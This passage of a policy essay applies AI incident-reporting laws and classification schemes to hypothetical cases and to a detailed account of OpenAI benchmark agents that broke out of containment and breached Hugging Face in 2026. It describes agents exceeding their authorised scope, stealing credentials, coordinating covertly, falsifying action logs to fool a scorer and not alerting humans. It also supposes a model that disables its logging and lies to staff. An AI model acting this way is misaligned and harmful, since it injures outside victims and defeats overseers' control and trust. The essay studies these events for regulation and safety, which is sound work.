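The database case is doubtful because a general-purpose coding agent probably isn't a high-risk system, and because it is unclear when losing data is serious harm to property. Under the Commission's draft, damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price, which few databases have. The draft also takes into account whether the owner can restore the property, so the loss might not count as serious if there is a good backup. But if the agent had irretrievably deleted a hospital's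 patient records, the draft would treat the loss as a sign of irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure.

Other laws may apply to the same deletion. If the customer is an essential entity under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, a loss of stored data can count as an incident whether or not AI caused it. Since September 11, the Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers of digital products to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning about an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A manufacturer might therefore have to report the deletion if an attacker used prompt injection to make the agent delete the data, but it is less certain that a report would be required if the agent deleted the data by mistake.

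The second case is hypothetical. A model running experiments inside the company that built it switches off the logging of its actions and tells staff that the logs are complete. This fits California's definition well if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the model only claims to have run tests that it skipped, it has deceived its developer but has hardly subverted any monitoring. The developer has to decide for itself whether the behavior meets the definition, and people outside the company may never see the evidence. In the EU, the case would become reportable if the model had also copied its own weights to an outside server, because the code of practice counts this as a cybersecurity breach.

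Whether the provider must report the benefits case depends on why the system was wrong. The draft's examples of reportable infringements all involve groups, such as people from certain neighbourhoods whom a credit-scoring system excludes. If the benefits system mostly refused applicants with foreign names, the provider would have to report it. If the errors fell at random on thousands of people, it's less clear which fundamental right the system infringed, even though the applicants would lose just as much money. The harm would still count if an official signed the refusals, because the draft includes harm caused by human decisions that relied on the system.

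Timing matters even more, because the duty to report may not begin until August 2030 if a ministry installed the system in 2026 and never significantly changed it. The two-day deadline for widespread infringements is unlikely to apply, because an infringement generally has to cause harm in several member states to count as widespread, and this system serves only one.

### Reporting before the facts are clear

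The law lets providers file an incomplete first report and finish it later. This is most useful for critical infrastructure, where a disruption must be irreversible to meet the definition but the report is due within two days. A provider can seldom know that soon whether a damaged network will recover. In its draft, the Commission therefore advises providers to file an initial report if irreversibility is still unclear, which in practice changes the trigger from "irreversible" to "possibly irreversible".

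An early report also protects evidence. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before investigating in ways that alter the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft includes software updates and modified logs among these changes. Engineers who want to repair a dangerous system immediately therefore have a reason to report first.

When the 15 days start is less clear. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft form, has separate fields for the date of the incident, its detection and the provider's "awareness date of reportability". Suppose the provider of the benefits system learns of the refusals on March 1, and its lawyers conclude on March 20 that they infringe fundamental rights. The report is due on March 16 if the 15 days run from the first date, and on April 4 if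 they run from the second. Counting from the later date would reward companies for slow legal advice, but counting from the earlier one could put the deadline before anyone had recognised the infringement.

When a company can't tell whether an event qualifies, its decision depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the event meets the definition, *M* the cost of failing to file a required report and *U* the cost of filing an unnecessary one. Reporting is the cheaper choice on average if

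p × M > (1 − p) × U, or p > U / (U + M).

If a missed report would harm a company nine times as much as an unnecessary one, the company should report whenever *p* is above 10%. If it fears the publicity from an unnecessary report as much as the penalty for a missed one, it should report only when *p* is above 50%. Two companies with identical events can therefore file very different numbers of reports.

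Companies may file incident reports that the AI Act does not require. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a possible example. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) had already identified judging seriousness consistently as a key difficulty, especially for high-risk systems.

### Misuse, malfunction and misconfiguration

Companies also have to describe what went wrong, and the usual terms assign responsibility. "Misuse" places it on the user, "malfunction" on the developer, and "misconfiguration" on whoever set up the system, who may be a customer or an outside tester.

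The Commission's draft limits serious incidents to cases in which people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and it excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors. A provider that labels an event unforeseeable misuse may therefore conclude that it has no duty to report it. EU medical device law is stricter with manufacturers because its definition of an incident includes user errors that result from a device's ergonomic features. For example, if a nurse presses the wrong button because two buttons look alike, the event still counts as an incident.

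Whether a system has malfunctioned depends partly on what its provider promised. Under the draft, a system malfunctions if it doesn't work as intended or falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. Suppose the documentation for the benefits system gives an error rate of 5%, and the system gets 4% of 100,000 claims wrong. It has made 4,000 mistakes but performed better than promised. The provider could argue that it doesn't have to report them, but it might still have to, because the draft also lists misclassifications as examples of incidents or malfunctions.

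Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents hides structural causes. The division draws attention to the last step before the harm, either someone's misuse or the system's unexpected behaviour, and away from the conditions that made that step likely. In the benefits case, the ministry may have cut the staff who used to review refusals. No user did anything malicious and the software met its specification, but the applicants would probably have received their money if someone had had time to read their files.

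It is hard to base a reporting duty on structural causes, because the duty has to fall on a particular party who knows enough to fill in a form. But the form can still let that party report such causes. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the reporting party uses the EU's form to describe what went wrong with the system and the likely cause, and leaves definitive root causes to the final report. The OECD's reporting framework distinguishes direct causes from contributing factors and has categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. Overreliance comes closest to the ministry's problem, but it describes how people treated the system's output rather than why nobody was available to check it.

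A single label can leave out part of an incident's cause. Meta, for example, attributed an incident during a test in August 2026 to a partner's misconfiguration. If this is right, the partner should correct its setup, and the incident is weaker evidence about the safeguards in Meta's product. But a misconfiguration only explains how the model could do something the testers had meant to prevent, not why it did so or why one wrong setting was enough. Meta is also one of the two companies that might be at fault, so an analyst would want the partner's account and the logs before coding the cause as "known".

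Labels of this kind also matter under California's definition, which excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. If a model deceives its developer during a badly configured test of something else, such as its hacking skills, the exemption probably doesn't apply. A developer that labels the event only as "testing" could overlook its duty to report it.

### Near misses

The strongest reason to include near misses is that reporting them lets authorities act before anyone is hurt. The Commission's draft gives early warning as the first purpose of Article 73, yet the definition requires actual harm. If the benefits ministry noticed the faulty refusals an hour before the letters went out, the provider would have no duty to report them, and another country that had bought the same software might send out faulty refusals the next day.

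Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries systematically monitor near misses and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. They also cite a proposal by Dixon and Frase, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, to require reports of near misses and of incidents of any severity. Supporters of reporting all incidents argue that some harms look trivial individually and are severe only in aggregate.

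The main objections to reporting near misses are that it burdens companies and authorities, and that near misses are harder to compare than deaths because identifying one requires a judgement about what might have happened. Suppose AI systems cause 5 serious harms and 500 near misses a year. If companies report all the harms and 20% of the near misses, the authority receives 105 reports. If they become more diligent and report 40% of the near misses the following year, it receives 205, although the systems are just as safe. An authority that reads each report by hand may also take longer to reach the five that involve harm.

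Counting harms and near misses separately would easily solve the problem with the totals. The reporting burden is harder to reduce, but lawmakers can require reports of only some near misses. California includes one narrowly defined kind, deception that subverts a developer's controls. NIS2 includes incidents that could cause severe operational disruption as well as those that have. Both laws select events that are rare or dangerous enough to justify a report before any harm occurs. For AI systems, a similar list might include the theft of a frontier model's weights or an agent's unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. These events are easier to recognise quickly than a general "potential for harm".

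### What the reports can count

Legal reports could be better evidence than news stories in some respects, because providers have access to logs and may have to disclose embarrassing failures they would never volunteer. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU's form also has fields for the product's identifier in an EU database and its software version, which the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC lack. Authorities could therefore see whether several failures came from the same release and compare the number of reports with the number of registered systems. The resulting rate would still be crude, because the number of people using each system can vary enormously.

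Totals across categories would be less reliable, partly because EU law requires many failures to be reported under other rules. Under the Commission's draft, providers of AI for electricity, water, gas, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure would report only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73, since other laws already cover the rest. The draft gives the example of a system that systematically cuts power to low-income areas. If the same system cut power to rich and poor areas alike, the report would go to a different authority under a different law. Article 73 statistics could therefore include few power grid disruptions even if AI often caused them.

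Some events could also appear more than once. A provider has to notify the authority in each member state where an incident occurred, and each authority has to notify the Commission. An incident in three countries could produce three notifications, and only a shared identifier would show that they describe the same event.

Trends in EU reports will be difficult to interpret for several years. The number of reports will probably rise after December 2027, August 2028 and August 2030, simply because more providers will have to report. It could also rise if the final guidance drops the draft's requirement that rights infringements be large-scale to count. Once the rules have settled, an analyst could compare later years within a single category, such as deaths.

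Report counts from different jurisdictions are hard to compare because their laws define reportable failures differently. If the EU received 500 reports in a year and California received none, the difference wouldn't show that AI in California was safer. All 500 might concern loans, jobs and benefits, which California's definition wasn't written to cover. A model that deceived its developer might appear in neither total because the developer had decided that the risk wasn't "materially increased".

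## One incident under several taxonomies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform lets developers share AI models and datasets. Benchmark designers, security teams, incident analysts and regulators therefore all have reasons to classify the incident.

The public record is unusually detailed. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, reports findings from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI let the three researchers analyse at its offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

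### From a test to a break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark for hacking skills. In each task, the agent is given a software vulnerability and must use it to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. About 95% of those that joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

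The main events are not in dispute:

- **May:** Agents in training start leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplies software packages.
- **June 26 to July 7:** Agents gain administrator access to the service. OpenAI takes it offline on July 5 after an outage, replaces it and resumes testing on July 7.
- **July 8 to 10:** Agents reach the internet, set up a new message board and find Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online.
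- **July 11 to 13:** About 700 agents take part in the attack. They run their own code in Hugging Face's production systems and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face cuts off their access on July 13.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it didn't know who was responsible and had informed law enforcement.
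- **July 19 to 21:** An internal alert leads OpenAI to its own agents. It tells Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21.

The attribution is well supported because the two companies could match their records. Among the agents' files, OpenAI found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced during its own investigation.

The agents' motive for attacking is less certain. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours, agents had found a way to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified vulnerability. OpenAI hadn't included such a check, so the agents could have received full marks just by submitting the flags.

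The evidence about motive comes from a language model that classified 100 agents who joined during the busiest hour. When the model could assign several motives to each agent, it classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs. When it had to choose one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or runs for about 30%. The scorer therefore appears about twice as common a motive under single labels, but only slightly more common under multiple labels. Wijk and colleagues didn't check these classifications in detail, and they note that the two motives are hard to separate because an agent may read another's run to learn about the scorer. It is plausible that the agents were mainly interested in the scorer, but the evidence doesn't rule out OpenAI's account.

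The investigation had other limits. The classifying model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that it misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well the safeguards worked, so claims about either rest largely on OpenAI's own account.

### One attack, fourteen labels

The labels below are unofficial. They are based on the two August reports and on each scheme's rules, as its designers or others have described them. The schemes' own coders might choose different labels. A question mark indicates a doubtful label.

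| Scheme and facet | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MIT: entity | AI | Agents chose the target and carried out the attack |
| MIT: intent | Intentional (?) | The agents planned it, but OpenAI didn't |
| MIT: timing | Pre-deployment (?) | Internal test, outside victim |
| CSET: harm | Qualifies | A harmed entity, a harmful event and a direct link to an AI system |
| Goals, Methods, and Failures: goal | Exploiting software vulnerabilities | The task instructions |
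| Goals, Methods, and Failures: cause | Training that rewarded shortcuts ("potential") | OpenAI's review of past training runs |
| Agent Incident Registry: route of disclosure | Safety failure (?) | No outsider triggered the attack |
| Agent Incident Registry: causal role | Agent acted | No person approved the steps |
| Agent Incident Registry: harm | Realised | Hugging Face lost control of private data and credentials |
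| Agent Incident Registry: autonomy | Fully autonomous (?) | Days of activity far outside the assigned task |
| Agent Incident Registry: unit | One record | A campaign counts once |
| OWASP agentic list | Rogue agents; identity and privilege abuse; unexpected code execution | Evidence for all three in both reports |
| EU serious incident | Not under Article 73; possibly for the model's provider (?) | The high-risk rules don't apply yet |
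| California critical safety incident | Probably not (?) | No death or injury; the deception clause is arguable |

The intent cell depends on whose intent counts. The Record quotes Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as believing there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The software developer Willison (2026) files his posts about the event under "accidental-cyberattacks". Both descriptions are fair to OpenAI. But if the entity is the AI, it seems consistent to ask about the AI's intent. The agents planned their steps and often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

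This is enough to call the attack "intentional" in a functional sense, whether or not language models have intentions as people do. Calling it "unintentional" would group it with *Mata*, where nothing suggests that ChatGPT had a plan. A coder could also distinguish intent to get in from intent to do damage, but couldn't record the difference with MIT's single intent label. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

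The incident's timing is hard to classify for another reason. OpenAI had not deployed the research model and didn't intend to. It had deployed GPT-5.6 Sol, but the agents in the test ran without the public version's safeguards. The event happened before deployment if we go by the status of the model that did most of the work, but after deployment if we go by whether the system was already affecting outsiders. The first reading fits the usual meaning of "deployment" better, but it could mislead a regulator who assumes that a model can't hurt the public until its developer releases it.

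Whether a coder records an adversary depends partly on the date of coding. On July 16, people outside OpenAI knew only that an autonomous agent of unknown origin had attacked Hugging Face. A coder for the Agent Incident Registry would probably have chosen "in the wild", its category for attacks outside a test. After July 21, "safety failure" became the better label, because Kumar and colleagues reserve it for events without an adversary. The intrusion itself had not changed, and Hugging Face's security staff could still sensibly call the agents adversaries, since they had to stop them much as they would human attackers.

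It is also unclear whether the OWASP code for goal hijacking fits what happened on the message board. The code requires instructions or content from an attacker, but agents on the board took requests from other agents. The other agents don't seem to be attackers in this sense, because they were in the same test and wanted the same thing. Many agents had also started looking for ways to cheat before they found the board. Still, someone could have planted instructions there, and a later wave of messages with cryptographic signatures shows that some agents worried about impersonation.

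### About 700 agents, or one

Hugging Face's first disclosure attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent", in the singular. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues counted about 700 agents in the attack and about 1,200 that posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. These figures are compatible because they are counts of different things.

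The registry would create one record for the incident. Counting each agent separately would add 700 records, raising the number of safety failures from 92 to 792 and their share of the catalogue from 19% to 67%. One record is better for tracking trends, because otherwise one weekend at one company would dominate every statistic about agents that fail without an attacker.

Coding the incident as a whole isn't enough for studying how the attack spread. The 700 agents involved were at most about 3.5% of those that OpenAI launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. But among the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. Such behaviour therefore seems to have been rare overall but close to universal once agents had found one another. A safety team needs both figures, and would have to code each agent's run separately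 to get them.

Even the number of incidents is debatable. The agents also broke into a sandbox that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to anyone on the internet, and they used someone else's account with an unnamed storage provider. On July 19, agents gained control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI treats this compromise as separate from the chain that led to Hugging Face. A registry could reasonably follow OpenAI and create two records, while a harm database might list one incident with several victims.

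### The deception clause

California's definition is the hardest of the legal tests to apply. It counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody died or was injured. The harm was also far short of a catastrophe. The remaining clause covers models that deceive their developer to subvert controls or monitoring. It exempts tests of deception, but that exemption probably doesn't cover ExploitGym.

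Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had falsified the record of its actions. All the cases they noticed were small tests. The agents certainly tried to deceive, but their stated aim was nearly always to fool the automated scorer, and evidence that they wanted to fool people was rare and weak. Lawyers would have to decide whether a benchmark's scorer counts as "monitoring" and whether all this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

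The facts are also in some dispute. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues write that the agents altered outputs in the actual transcripts they reviewed. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI's graders and monitors rely on different logs from the ones it gave the investigators. A coder who read only OpenAI's report would have less reason to put a question mark in the California cell.

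In Europe, the duty on providers of general-purpose models may apply. This depends on whether the break-in counts as a serious cybersecurity breach involving one of OpenAI's models, and on how the rules treat a research model that was never on the market.

### Labels and remedies

Several of the labels point to a remedy, and OpenAI adopted most of these in some form:

| Label | Remedy it suggests | OpenAI's response |
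|---|---|---|
| Unexpected code execution | Stronger containment | Stopped the evaluation, restricted network access and required stronger isolation for risky code |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Better credential security | Removed a shared credential before the attack; afterwards alerted Hugging Face to the stolen ones |
| Training that rewarded shortcuts | Changes to training | Expanding the use of reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour, with thresholds for intervening in a run |
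| Rogue agents | Closer monitoring | Expanding the monitoring of agents' reasoning, with alerts to staff at any hour |
| Realised harm | Notification | Told Hugging Face and the public; writing a protocol for escalating misaligned behaviour |

OpenAI could fix only part of the credential problem. The agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, and better security at OpenAI wouldn't have removed them. Removing them was up to Hugging Face and its users, and the label "rogue agents" doesn't bring either to mind.

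The table leaves out one possible remedy, changing the scorer. Adding a strict check would make the benchmark's scores more valid, but an agent with an impossible task would still have the same reason to look for a way around it. The agents went to such lengths because they already believed, wrongly, that there was a strict check.

Removing the impossible tasks would address that reason directly. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Part of the difference may be due to time, because agents that worked longer were also more likely to join the board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to exploit as intended, more than the 22% that no model has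 solved, so either the estimate is too high or models have got some correct answers by unintended routes. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, but its plan of action doesn't include repairing the tasks.

None of the labels covers the decisions that OpenAI's staff made before the attack. On June 27, responders investigated an alert and traced it to ExploitGym agents, which were using the package service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In MIT's scheme, a coder who picks "AI" as the entity has nowhere to record the staff's decisions.

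The repair of July 5 and 6 shows how a correct label can be insufficient. Responders found a compromised service, blocked the vulnerable routes and reported the flaw to the software's developer. This would have been a good response to an ordinary software vulnerability, but it didn't change the agents, which still had impossible tasks and large budgets for working on them. OpenAI resumed testing on July 7, and the next day agents exploited a different flaw to reach the internet. The label "software vulnerability" didn't distinguish a flaw that needed only a patch from one that should also have led OpenAI to stop the test, so by the sufficiency criterion it wasn't adequate for deciding whether to restart.

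OpenAI similarly observes that the behaviour of agents doesn't always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident. Its new protocol will specify which teams must take part and who may pause an activity. A better taxonomy might not have prevented the attack, because the responders had already noticed the message board and might have let the test continue under any label. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but an attack is easier to catch once it is known.

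### Where the labels conflict

Most of the labels in the large table can be true at once, as they could for *Mata*, because they describe different aspects of an incident. For example, a model can do real harm before its release.

The registry differs in allowing only one route of disclosure per record. "In the wild" fits how Hugging Face experienced the event and "safety failure" fits how it started, so a coder has to drop one of two accurate descriptions. The rule about adversaries determines which one to keep, but applying it separates this attack from human attacks that the same defences might have stopped.

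The remaining disagreements between OpenAI and the investigators are about the agents' main goal, and apparently about whether tampering reached the logs that mattered, rather than about categories. Settling them would require reading more of the transcripts by hand and finding out which logs OpenAI's monitors use.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had also broken into real organisations during evaluations. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the evaluations were misconfigured and dated back to April. They involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

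The registry would probably group the two cases together as safety failures in which an agent acted and harm occurred. Both would also fit CSET's harm taxonomy and METR's broader collection. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* puts that collection at 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Grouping the two cases together is the useful choice for a regulator deciding whether to make companies report breaches that occur during testing, because the victims in both were outsiders who hadn't agreed to take part.

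A taxonomy of causes would more likely separate them. OpenAI had tried to block internet access, and its agents exploited unknown flaws to get around the block. If Anthropic's description is right, the main fault in its case was how people had set up the tests. Checking the configuration before each run could prevent a repeat of that, but it wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents. As with Meta's test, however, "misconfigured" is the developer's own label and doesn't explain the model's behaviour.

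The intent label could also separate the cases. OpenAI's agents often recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. If Anthropic's models believed the three organisations were practice targets, they intended to break in but not to attack anyone real, and "rogue agents" would describe them poorly. If they realised that the targets were real and continued, the two cases are much more alike, and better configuration would be only part of the remedy.
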